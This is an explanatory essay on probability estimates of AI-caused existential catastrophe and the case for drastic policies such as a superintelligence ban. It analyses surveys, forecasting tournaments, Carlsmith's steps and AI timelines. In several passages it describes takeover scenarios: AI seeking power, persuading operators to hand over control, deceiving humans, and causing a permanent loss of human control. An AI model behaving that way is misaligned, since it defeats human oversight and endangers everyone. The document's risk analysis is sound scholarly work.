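# Catastrophe probabilities and the case for extreme AI policy

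## The argument from a probability to a drastic policy

Some researchers, politicians and writers hold that artificial intelligence (AI) may soon cause human extinction, and that governments should therefore take measures they would never consider for an ordinary technology. These measures go as far as a worldwide ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at nearly every intellectual task. The argument depends on factual claims about how likely the catastrophe is, how soon it could come and how much a ban would help. It also depends on value judgments, such as whose lives count and what a state may force on people.

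The argument reached a mass audience in September 2026. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, resigned and wrote on X that the people building AI believe "it could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's work on alignment science, which aims to make AI systems behave as people intend, replied that Coxon was right. He put the chance above 10% within the next decade and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). He was talking about future systems that might improve themselves. He considered the risk from existing models low, according to Maxwell's *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* (2026). Two days later Coxon's post had passed 150 million views, according to Fortune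 (2026).

Many readers objected to the number itself. Jake Gold, a software engineer, accepted that AI poses serious risks but called it irresponsible to publish a figure with no evidence behind it. He pointed out that nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI and that no field has a track record of predicting one. In *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, Gold (2026) asked people at AI companies to keep warning the public but leave out the percentages. Another engineer, Bryan Cantrill, complained that explanations of how AI would kill people "always rely on hand-wavy extrapolation into the future" (quoted in Willison, 2026). In October the economist Tim Harford was still asking what such forecasts are for. In *The problem with P(doom)*, Harford (2026) doubted that exchanging them is a good way to start a conversation about regulation. Some people also suggested that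 fear might be good marketing for Anthropic, which was weeks away from selling shares to the public.

The mathematician Timothy Gowers admitted that he had avoided the subject partly because a high enough probability of catastrophe would give him moral responsibilities he would rather not have. His worry assumes that those responsibilities follow fairly directly from the probability.

### What the numbers refer to

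An existential catastrophe is either human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects, for example if people survive but lose control of the world to machines for good. P(doom) is a person's estimate of the probability that AI causes such a catastrophe. Scribner (2026) notes in *Here's how AI could kill us all* that some people who quote a p(doom) mean extinction, while others include the collapse of civilization or the loss of human control over society. A p(doom) is meaningless unless the person giving it specifies the outcome and the time period.

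The statements of that September differ in both outcome and time frame. Hubinger's 10% refers to the death of every human within ten years. His colleague Samuel Marks wrote of extinction "or similarly bad outcomes", possibly in the next few years, and gave no number. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had earlier given a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", without defining the outcome or giving a date. Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board that same week, expected superintelligence without better alignment to lead to a permanent loss of control, after which "most people could die". Such a loss of control would be an existential catastrophe even without extinction. An average of these estimates would not be the probability of any defined outcome.

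Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) adds that people inside and outside AI labs can understand the same probability differently. Inside a lab, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology, but a passenger who heard that figure from an aircraft maker's head of safety would get off the plane. The passenger loses little by doing so, perhaps only a missed appointment. Whether a society could adopt a drastic AI policy with as little loss is a separate question from how likely a catastrophe is.

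The standard way to combine the two questions is to calculate expected value, the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A one-in-ten chance of losing 50 dollars has an expected value of minus 5 dollars. The probabilities rest on empirical premises, which are claims about what is, what will happen or what causes what. The values rest on moral premises, which are claims about what matters, how much it matters, or what may be done to people.

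### From safety spending to force

Policies against AI catastrophe differ enormously in what they ask of people. In rough order of severity:

1. Safety spending. A government or charity pays for research and forbids nothing. The Mathematical AI Safety Institute, which the Fields medallist Jacob Tsimerman announced in September 2026, is an undertaking of this sort.
2. Licensing. Companies may build advanced systems, but they need a regulator's approval first.
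3. Conditional limits on capability. Certain abilities stay off limits until developers can show that they have them under control.
4. A temporary pause. All work above some threshold stops until a date or a condition arrives.
5. A global ban. Every country forbids the technology, with no end date. Darren Jones, a former UK Treasury minister, answered Coxon's post with a call for a multinational treaty on superintelligent AI, and a ban would be the strictest form such a treaty could take.
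6. Enforcement by force. States seize, sabotage or bomb the computing centers of a country that refuses to comply.

A policy is extreme if its cost or coercion would be unacceptable in ordinary regulation. The last two steps and a permanent pause easily qualify. Even the first step would qualify if the spending reached several percent of GDP.

A bill now before the US Congress combines four of these steps. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026. The summary they released beforehand, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, gives two alternative definitions of superintelligence. A system counts if it matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or if someone could easily modify it to do so. It also counts if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including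 by overthrowing the US government. The bill would ban developing or deploying such a system, and a new cabinet department would supervise the destruction of any that existed. Individuals who broke the law would face up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face the "corporate death penalty". The sponsors compare the prison terms to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

The pause is separate from the ban and would also apply to less capable systems. It would start immediately and cover systems whose training took 10^25 or more arithmetic operations (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*). It would end when the department is fully staffed and has set clear rules. After that, a company would need a federal charter to build or sell advanced AI, and would have to submit its plans before development and get final approval before public release.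 The United States would also seek international agreements and use tools such as export controls to prevent superintelligence worldwide.

The most contested clause concerns "precursor" traits. The bill lists six that "could lead to" superintelligence, and it would ban anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one of them. The first is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. Others, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), include the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify its own functions. Del Schlangen, in Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), cites the sponsors' own statement, in a press release, that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI". If that is true, the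 bill would outlaw products already on sale, and because the criminal penalties cover reckless violations, a developer could be guilty without intending to break the law. Casar has said that the bill would not pause all AI and that he looks forward to medical breakthroughs. He has since spoken of a "skinny bill" aimed only at recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs and builds better AI. That would move the proposal from the fifth step down to the third.

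Sanders defended the bill with the image of a car racing towards a cliff, saying "You hit the brakes." Accepting this image means accepting that the drop is certain, that the brakes work, and that stopping has almost no downside. In the same week, President Donald Trump described a race with China in which whoever gets to superintelligence first wins, which implies that the United States would lose if it slowed down alone.

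### The argument in seven premises

Spelled out, the argument for any policy on the scale needs the following.

1. Probability (empirical). Without the policy, AI will cause an existential catastrophe within a stated period with probability p.
2. Timing (empirical). The danger may come soon enough that the policy has to start now, before better evidence is in.
3. Effect (empirical). With the policy in force, the probability falls to q. The risk reduction, r, is p minus q, in percentage points.
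4. Cost (mostly empirical). The policy costs C, which includes the money, the burden of enforcement, and the benefits of AI that people forgo.
5. Value of what is lost (mostly moral). The catastrophe would destroy something worth V.
6. Attitude to risk (moral). It is right to weigh a loss by its probability, even when the probability is small and the loss enormous.
7. Limits on coercion (moral). The state may impose on people what the policy demands.

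If all seven hold, and the numbers come out right, the government should adopt the policy.

Two of the labels include "mostly" because the quantities they describe depend on both facts and moral judgments. How many medical discoveries a pause would delay is a factual question, but weighing those discoveries against lost liberty and dollars on a single scale takes a moral judgment. V depends more on moral judgment. A census can supply the number of living people, but whether the total should include people who might be born in the year 2500 is a moral question.

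Hubinger's post supplies the first premise and part of the second but none of the other five, so a person can accept his probability and still oppose the Act. Conversely, a person can reject the risk of extinction and still support a restriction. The computer scientist Cal Newport does not believe that AI agents built on language models can become superintelligent and threaten human existence. But in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, he wants the companies to stop building agents that are equipped with hacking tools and left to run for days without supervision or safety checks. He thinks that such agents will do great harm, though well short of extinction, and that stopping would cost the companies essentially no revenue, so the case for this policy does not depend on p(doom).

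### The test, with numbers

Premises 1 to 5 combine into a single test. A policy passes if the risk reduction multiplied by the value at stake exceeds the cost:

r × V > C

Timing affects r because a policy can reduce only the risk that falls within its lifetime. Whether this is the right test depends on premise 6. Premise 7 is not part of the test and can rule out a policy that passes it.

The same inequality gives a break-even probability, the probability of catastrophe at which a policy's expected benefits equal its costs. If the policy removes a share f of the risk, then r is f times p, and the break-even probability is C ÷ (f × V). A costlier policy needs a higher p, and so does one that removes less of the risk, even if its cost is small compared with the loss from a catastrophe.

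Gowers (2026) reasons in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* that if mathematicians could cut the probability of extinction by AI by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million, which is 0.001 times a little over eight billion people. This works only if the 0.1% means percentage points, say from 10% to 9.9%. Cutting a 10% risk by a thousandth of itself would lower it by only 0.01 points, for about 800,000 expected lives. The eight million is an average over possible outcomes. In 999 cases out of a thousand, the policy makes no difference to whether humanity survives, and in the remaining one it saves everybody.

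Suppose that the risk of extinction is 10% over ten years, that a ten-year policy removes a hundredth of that risk, and that the policy delays medicines that would have saved three million people. These figures are invented, and were chosen so that both sides of the test are counted in lives. In a world of eight billion people, the policy saves an expected eight million lives, more than the three million lost to the delay, so it passes the test. It would break even if the risk of extinction were 3.75%. Each row below changes one premise of this case, except that the row on value also keeps the higher number of deaths from the row above it.

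| Premise changed | New assumption | Expected lives saved | Lives forgone | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | The case as described | 8 million | 3 million | Passes |
| Probability | The risk is 1%, not 10% | 0.8 million | 3 million | Fails |
| Timing | The 10% spreads evenly over fifty years, and the policy lasts ten | 1.6 million | 3 million | Fails |
| Effect | Work moves to less careful developers, which adds 0.05 points of risk | Minus 4 million | 3 million | Fails |
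| Cost | The delayed medicines would have saved 12 million | 8 million | 12 million | Fails |
| Value | The cost is 12 million, but a hundred future people count for each living one | 808 million | 12 million | Passes |
| Attitude to risk | The government ignores any change smaller than one percentage point | Counted as zero | 3 million | Fails |
| Coercion | Enforcement needs air strikes that the government holds to be wrong whatever the sum | 8 million | 3 million | Passes, but forbidden |

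A tenfold drop in the probability of catastrophe is enough to make the policy not worth its cost, and p(doom) estimates differ by more than that. The safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy's is 99.99%. The value at stake can vary even more. In the table, counting future people multiplied it by about a hundred, on a fairly modest assumption about how many there will be, and this justified a policy that had not been worth its cost. Whether the probability or the values matter more to the conclusion depends on how much people disagree about each, and on how close the policy already was to breaking even.

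A drastic policy also has to be compared with the milder policies that a government usually has available, and this matters most for the most severe policies. Suppose that licensing would reduce a 10% risk of extinction to 6%, and a global ban would reduce it to 5%. Compared with doing nothing, the ban reduces the risk by five percentage points, which amounts to 400 million expected lives. Compared with licensing, it reduces the risk by one point, or 80 million expected lives. That benefit has to outweigh the additional harms and burdens of a ban, including the medicines forgone, the policing, and perhaps a confrontation with a country that will not sign. It may do so, but showing that the risk is 10% is not enough to give a reason to prefer the ban to licensing.

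## Where the probabilities come from and how far they can be trusted

The test needs a value for p, the probability of an existential catastrophe if governments do not adopt the policy. Nobody can measure it. The figures come from surveys of AI researchers, forecasting tournaments, individual experts, and models that multiply several smaller guesses together. They range from nearly 0% to nearly 100%. Much of that range is real disagreement, but some of it arises because people answered different questions.

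### Surveys of AI researchers

The largest survey dates from October 2023. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed researchers who had published at one of six leading AI venues the year before. About 18,500 of the email addresses worked, and 2,778 people answered, a response rate of 15%. The survey team kept the invitation vague about the subject so that people who worry about AI would not be especially likely to accept.

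The survey asked for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", which is roughly an existential catastrophe and is broader than extinction. The question had three versions, which differed in the cause and the period, and no respondent saw more than one.

| Cause and period in the question | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
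| Future AI advances, no period | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI, no period | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

The last row is odd because its median is twice as high as the median for AI causing such an outcome in any way. Losing control of AI is only one of those ways, so it cannot be more likely than all of them together. The same gap appeared in the 2022 edition of the survey. Perhaps people find a disaster easier to imagine, and so more likely, when the question names a way for it to happen.

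The choice of average matters too. In the first row, the mean is three times the median because a minority of researchers gave very high figures. A policy worth adopting only if the risk is above 10% would be justified if we used the mean but not if we used the median.

Wording can make a far bigger difference than this. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk differed by a factor of almost a million depending on how the researchers asked the question. Estimates were much lower when the question included the odds of some other unlikely events.

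The estimates also depend on who answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of the audience at an event on the subject at Harvard University, which used a slightly altered version of the question in the first row. The audience's average before the event was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% for the researchers. Much of the difference probably comes from who chooses to attend such an event, though AI had also advanced a good deal in the two years between the surveys.

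In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 language models the first question word for word. The median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers ran from 3.5% to 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for the human researchers. Kauk thinks the models are probably repeating what people have written, including published polls, in which case their agreement is not independent evidence. People who ask a chatbot about the risk may therefore wrongly conclude that human experts agree.

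### Tournaments and panels

Forecasting tournaments are meant to improve on surveys by having participants argue with each other and rewarding them for doing it well. The best known is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. It had 169 participants, according to Hadshar, who wrote about it with the institute. Eighty-nine were experts in various fields, and 80 were superforecasters, people with a record of unusual accuracy on questions about the near future.

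The AI experts' median probability of human extinction caused by AI by 2100 was 3%, and the superforecasters' was 0.38%. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who consider this the best exercise of its kind but reject its results, report the spread within each group in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. A quarter of the AI experts gave 12% or more, and another quarter gave 0.25% or less. The top quarter of superforecasters gave 1% or more, and the bottom quarter gave figures too close to zero to read on the organizers' graph.

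Four months of discussion barely moved either side. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views when events are unlikely to embarrass them. That would explain why the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not the near future. These participants also overestimated how worried everyone else was. Later, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* reported forecasts of 20% for a group of concerned experts and 0.12% for a group of sceptics, this time for existential catastrophe by 2100.

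The 2022 tournament ended shortly before the release of ChatGPT, so its figures are a record of what people thought then. A newer set comes from a standing panel that the institute polled between 19 May and 10 June 2026. The panel considered a catastrophe, caused directly by AI, that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The experts' medians, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, depend on how far AI has come by 2030:

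| AI in 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress: a capable assistant to human workers | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress: matches or surpasses the best humans | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The 3% from 2022 was for extinction, while the 10% in the corner of this table is for an event that kills a tenth of humanity, from which the survivors might recover. The difference between the two figures therefore doesn't show that experts have become three times as worried. The table's question also doesn't cover cases where AI takes permanent control of the world while killing relatively few people. Each figure in the table is conditional on one kind of progress, so to get an overall probability, a reader would have to decide how likely each kind is.

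### Named estimates and their conditions

The individual estimates that circulated in September 2026 were mostly higher than the panel's. Besides Hubinger's figure of more than 10% within a decade, *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) lists two others. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the risk of human extinction at about 50%, without giving a timeframe. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years if there is no regulation and no coordinated slowdown.

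Because of his condition, Williams's number is the only one of the three that clearly estimates the risk without the policy, which is the risk premise 1 is about. People who expect governments to step in will have a lower p(doom) for that reason, so it would be a mistake to use their low figure as an argument against stepping in. A reader who commented on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay gave the example of an asteroid. If astronomers found a large one heading for Earth, people would probably try to deflect it and might well succeed. The chance of extinction would therefore be lower than the chance of a collision course, but that would not be a reason to cancel the deflection.

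The same reader doubted that anyone can define a world without an AI policy. Companies try to make their systems controllable because customers want products that follow instructions. Some safety work would therefore continue under any policy or none, and two people who both say "without regulation" may be assuming different amounts of it.

### Multiplying the steps

Some people try to make their guesses less arbitrary by breaking the catastrophe into steps. They estimate the probability of each step assuming all the earlier ones have happened, then multiply these estimates to get the probability of the whole sequence. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith did this for the period up to 2070 in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). The second column below gives his figures. The other two columns show how the product changes if every step's probability is 15 percentage points lower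 or higher, with the final step capped at 100%.

| Step | Carlsmith | Lower | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| People can build AI that plans and acts strategically with advanced abilities | 65% | 50% | 80% |
| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 65% | 95% |
| Building it with safe goals is much harder than building it with unsafe ones | 40% | 25% | 55% |
| Some of these systems seek power in harmful ways | 65% | 50% | 80% |
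| This grows until humanity has lost power permanently | 40% | 25% | 55% |
| The loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 80% | 100% |
| **Product** | **5%** | **0.8%** | **18%** |

Each of the changes is moderate. Two people could reasonably disagree about whether the third step has a 25% or a 55% chance. But after six such disagreements, all in the same direction, one person's total is more than twenty times the other's. Even if one person's probability is only one and a half times the other's at each of six steps, their totals differ by a factor of about eleven. Carlsmith called his own numbers subjective and unstable, and he later raised his total to more than 10%.

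The method can also bias the estimate downward. Splitting a sequence into more steps tends to lower the product, because people are reluctant to write 99% even for a step that follows almost automatically from the one before. Leaving out other routes to the same disaster also lowers the estimate. Carlsmith said he would probably add a percentage point or two for scenarios that did not fit his steps.

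Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, include a second route. In their model p₁ is the probability that AI arrives that can do every economically valuable task better than people, and p₂ the probability that it then takes over the most important decisions. With probability p₃ its goals conflict with human flourishing from the start. If they do not, something may still go wrong later, for example because circumstances change, and with probability p₄ the AI does not correct its goals when that happens. The total is the sum of the two routes:

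p(doom) = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ + p₁ × p₂ × (1 − p₃) × p₄

If every step has a 50% probability, the first route contributes 12.5% and the second 6.25%, for a total of about 19%. Now suppose researchers find a way to guarantee good goals at the start, so that p₃ is zero. This removes the first route's 12.5%, but the total falls by only half that much, to 12.5%, because the worlds that would have ended by the first route are now exposed to the second.

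By changing the values for the steps, Growiec and Prettner can match almost anybody's p(doom), from below 0.01% (the computer scientist Yann LeCun) to above 95% (the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky). They chose the values to fit the totals, and they warn readers not to attribute those values to the people concerned. The exercise is a good way to find out where two people disagree, but it gives no reason to believe either of them, since values can be found to fit any total.

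### The case for ignoring the numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should not base policy on any of these figures. They do not object to forecasting extinction as an academic activity, and they accept that it may help private companies. They think governments are different, partly because a state that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification. A forecaster could supply one by pointing to similar past cases or deriving the number from a theory, or could instead ask to be trusted because of a good forecasting record. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these approaches works for extinction by AI.

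Forecasters can estimate a probability from a set of similar past cases, which they call a reference class. An insurer, for example, estimates a driver's risk of an accident from the records of similar drivers. Choosing a reference class always takes judgment, and two insurers with different records might arrive at risks 20% apart, which is good enough for selling insurance. Political events are harder to forecast this way because they may have no close precedent. No country had ever left the eurozone when people began to forecast a Greek exit, but Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose research gave superforecasters their name, pointed out that one could treat it as another failed negotiation or another withdrawal from an international agreement. For extinction by AI, people have tried using the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths as reference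 classes. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the main unknowns are whether anyone will develop superintelligent AI and whether people will lose control of it, and that these precedents have no bearing on either.

A good theory can make up for a lack of precedents, as it does for asteroids. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from these to how often large ones occur, though nobody has seen one. Data from nuclear weapons tests help them estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin agriculture. There is no comparable physics for AI. Some researchers have estimated how much computation a machine would need for human-level intelligence by comparing it with the brain, but their assumptions are much less certain than those about asteroids. Besides, an estimate of when such a machine might exist would not settle whether anyone could control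 it.

The remaining basis for a probability is personal judgment. The participants in the 2022 tournament wrote down their reasons, which Narayanan and Kapoor found were mostly speculation that anyone might engage in. For example, AI might persuade the operators of critical systems to hand over control. It might accidentally kill everyone by cooling the planet to make computers run faster. Or it might look for resources in space and leave people alone. Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to such speculation, but they deny that it makes a forecaster's hunch more credible than anyone else's.

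A forecaster's good record on other questions adds little credibility to a forecast of extinction. Few people would believe a prediction that aliens will land within a year, even from someone who had called many elections correctly. A correct forecast of extinction also cannot earn the forecaster credit, because nobody would survive to give it.

### A hundred million forecasts

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that even a very long track record could hide a large error about rare events. They imagine two forecasters, F and G, who know the true probability of every event they forecast. These probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always reports the true probability. G does too, but never reports less than 1%. G therefore gives a one-in-a-million event a probability of 1%, which is ten thousand times too high.

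It would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that F outscores G under the logarithmic score, which depends on the logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to what happened. G departs from the truth on only 1% of events, and even there the expected difference in score is tiny, so the average difference over all events is on the order of 0.01 squared, or one ten-thousandth. Luck changes both scores by far more than that, and its effect on an average shrinks only with the square root of the number of forecasts, so getting it down to one ten-thousandth takes about 10,000 squared forecasts. Under the Brier score, which uses squared errors, the difference is smaller still, and it would take about a trillion forecasts.

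Narayanan and Kapoor go too far in concluding that a habit of overestimating rare events is undetectable in practice. They reach their figure of a hundred million forecasts by assuming that F and G forecast different events. If both answered the same questions, luck would affect their scores equally wherever they agreed, and something like a hundred thousand forecasts would be enough. An examiner could also ignore total scores and check only the events to which G gave a 1% chance. If 300 independent events really have a 1% chance each, there is a 95% chance that at least one will happen. If the true chance is one in a million, almost certainly none will. A few hundred 1% forecasts could therefore reveal that G overestimates rare events.

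Those few hundred forecasts do not exist for AI. They would have to be about rare events similar enough to extinction by AI that skill at predicting those events would carry over to predicting extinction. This is the same problem as with the election forecaster and the aliens.

### Do the guesses lean high?

There are also reasons to expect the guesses to be too high. People often go into AI research because they believe that AI can change the world, and their colleagues reinforce that belief. Narayanan and Kapoor write that in the smaller AI safety community, a high p(doom) has become a sign of commitment. Forecasters as a group overlap with people who already worry about existential risk. Later forecasters may also copy published medians because they have nothing better to go on, which would narrow the range without making it more accurate. The language models that cluster around 10% may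 be an extreme case of such copying.

The evidence on selection bias is mixed. The Harvard audience shows how much it can matter, but Grace and colleagues looked for bias in who answered their survey and found none that would change the results much. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that there are also reasons to underestimate the risk. They leave these aside because they think the burden of proof is on those who want to restrict freedom. That may be a good rule for governments, but it does not show that the estimates are too high.

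Narayanan and Kapoor also blame the scoring. Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens receives an infinite penalty, while one who gives 1% to something that never happens loses almost nothing. They infer that forecasters who are unsure will choose a figure near the top of their range. But suppose a forecaster thinks the true risk is equally likely to be 10% or 0.1%. The average, about 5%, is the correct probability to use in an expected-value calculation, and it is fifty times the lower figure but only half the upper one. So an honest, unbiased estimate from someone who is very unsure will often look high.

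### What the numbers are still good for

A government that refuses to use a probability still has to make a decision, and that decision implies one. The ten-year policy in the worked example broke even at a 3.75% risk of extinction. A minister who accepts the rest of that calculation but rejects the policy is acting as if the risk were below 3.75%, unless the minister rejects it under premise 7, in which case the probability doesn't affect the decision. Narayanan and Kapoor also rely on unstated probabilities when they say that restricting AI development is likely to increase existential risk, and when they recommend policies that would do good "even if the risk is negligible".

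The reader who asked whether uncertainty "cuts both ways" raised a related problem. If the forecasts are too unreliable to show that the risk is high, they are also too unreliable to show that it is low. Governments should then want policies that do good on balance if the risk is large, as well as policies that do good if it is negligible. Narayanan and Kapoor's recommendation covers only the case where the risk is negligible.

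Numerical forecasts can also be checked against outcomes, whereas an expert who says that something is "unlikely" can claim to have been right whatever happens. Of the 172 questions in the 2022 tournament, 38 now have answers. In July 2025 AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The superforecasters had given that outcome a probability of 2.3% and the experts 8.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Across four measures of AI progress, the superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts 24.6%.

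The results undermine one possible reason for a very low estimate of extinction risk, that advanced AI is a long way off, but they don't show that the experts are right about extinction. Over all 38 questions, which also covered subjects such as climate technology and nuclear weapons, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups did no better than simply predicting that nothing would change. The Forecasting Research Institute found no correlation between participants' accuracy on these questions and their views of the long-term risks, so the record so far gives little reason to prefer 3% to 0.38%.

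A few months before the tournament, its organizers Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that tournaments are poorly suited to the subject, because feedback on accuracy is slow and good short-term proxies for long-term outcomes are hard to find. The two camps disagree little about forecasting nearer, better-defined events. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves want more forecasts of AI's effects on jobs and military spending, where a forecaster can build a meaningful track record.

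### What survives a hundredfold spread

Suppose a government cannot narrow the range any further. It could take 12% as the high figure, since the top quarter of the AI experts in 2022 gave estimates of at least that much. It could take a hundredth of that, 0.12%, as the low figure, since Narayanan and Kapoor put the gap between the top quarter of the AI experts and the bottom quarter of the superforecasters at a factor of at least a hundred. In a world of eight billion people, and for a policy that lasts as long as the danger does, the expected number of lives saved is as follows.

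| Share of the risk that the policy removes | If the risk is 12% | If the risk is 0.12% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6 million | 96,000 |
| 10% | 96 million | 960,000 |
| 50% | 480 million | 4.8 million |

A policy passes at both ends of the range if it causes fewer deaths than the right-hand figure, and fails at both if it causes more than the middle figure. Research funding could easily pass at both ends, even if it removes only a hundredth of the risk. The dispute over p(doom) changes the result only for policies between the two figures. For example, a ban that halved the risk but delayed medicines that would have saved 20 million people would pass comfortably at 12% and fail at 0.12%.

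Expert estimates vary too widely for a figure of 10% to justify a global ban, unless the ban has very small downsides or is very effective. But the guesswork in the estimates doesn't justify doing nothing either, because even a risk of 0.12% amounts to 9.6 million expected deaths. Some people's estimates are much lower. At one in a million, a ban that halved the risk would save an expected 4,000 lives, and hardly any drastic measure could be justified.

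Some comparisons hold whatever the probability of catastrophe. If two policies cost the same and one removes twice as large a share of the risk, that policy is better whether the risk is 12% or 0.12%. Similarly, the 2026 panel could be right that rapid progress makes the risk over the century about five times as high, even if all its estimates are ten times too high.

For the policies in between, a government might average the high figure and the low one. Equal weights give about 6%, which is proportionally much closer to the pessimists' figure. The policy from the worked example, with its break-even point of 3.75%, passes if the government gives the 12% figure a weight of at least 31%. But the government would have to choose that weight by judging whose forecasts to trust, and the 38 questions answered so far are not enough to decide this.

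## What the expected date of advanced AI changes

A government weighing a ten-year ban on superintelligence needs to know how much of the risk falls within those ten years. A 10% figure with no time period doesn't show this. Growiec and Prettner note that p(doom) typically means the probability of extinction within the 21st century, but several figures circulating in September 2026 covered far shorter periods. Hubinger's 10% was for the next ten years. Two weeks later, The Irish Times used the same percentage with a much nearer date in *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026).

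Converting each total to a yearly risk makes such figures comparable. If the yearly risk y never changes, humanity survives n years with probability (1 − y)^n. A total risk P over n years therefore gives:

y = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/n)

| Total risk | Period | Risk per year |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75 years, roughly the rest of the century | 0.14% |
| 10% | 10 years | 1.05% |
| 10% | September 2026 to the end of 2030 | 2.4% |
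| 70% (Marcus Williams's estimate) | 3 years | 33% |

With eight billion people, a risk of 1.05% a year means about 84 million expected deaths annually, and 0.14% means about 11 million. If the 10% risk is spread over 75 years, only 1.4 percentage points fall within the worked example's ten-year policy. The policy then saves an expected 1.1 million lives, fewer than the three million deaths it causes. The economist Charles Jones also gets different answers for different periods when he calculates how much it is worth spending to reduce the risk.

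A constant yearly risk is a simplifying assumption, though. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel forecast the risk of a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity if AI makes rapid progress by 2030. Its forecasts work out at about 0.2% a year until 2050 and 0.1% a year afterwards. Many of the people who worry most expect hardly any risk until AI surpasses human researchers, and a great deal in the few years after that. If they are right, a ten-year ban that expires just before those years would prevent almost nothing unless people used the time to make AI safer.

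### Where the forecasts stand

The shortest prominent timelines come from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 2026) forecasts that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will likely arrive in 2027, meaning that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. It also gives a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much, so they describe a world without the policy, as the argument for a ban requires.

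The group's forecasts have changed quickly. In April the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that one member, Daniel Kokotajlo, had moved his median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, described their timelines as only slightly shorter. They changed their minds in November, mainly because of a report by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice the earlier rate, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times would have been unsurprising. The earlier rate is the one between March 2024 and October 2025, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Lifland and colleagues inferred that AI itself was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, under even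 their most aggressive model, the chance of that much speedup by November was less than 4%.

The model gave this outcome such a low probability that there is reason to doubt the model, and the group has not worked out where it went wrong. When adjusted to fit METR's estimate, the model gives a median date of February 2027 for the Superhuman AI Researcher. Simpler extrapolations, based on evidence such as employees' reports of how much AI helps them, give dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. Outsiders can't check most of the evidence that METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) relied on, because Anthropic redacted it. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations.

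METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task it completes half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. On 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons on largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months and that the best public models reach up to 27 hours. Time horizons measure ability, and no particular number of hours corresponds to superintelligence. Models did much worse at work that requires judgment. When METR asked them to design new evaluations of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

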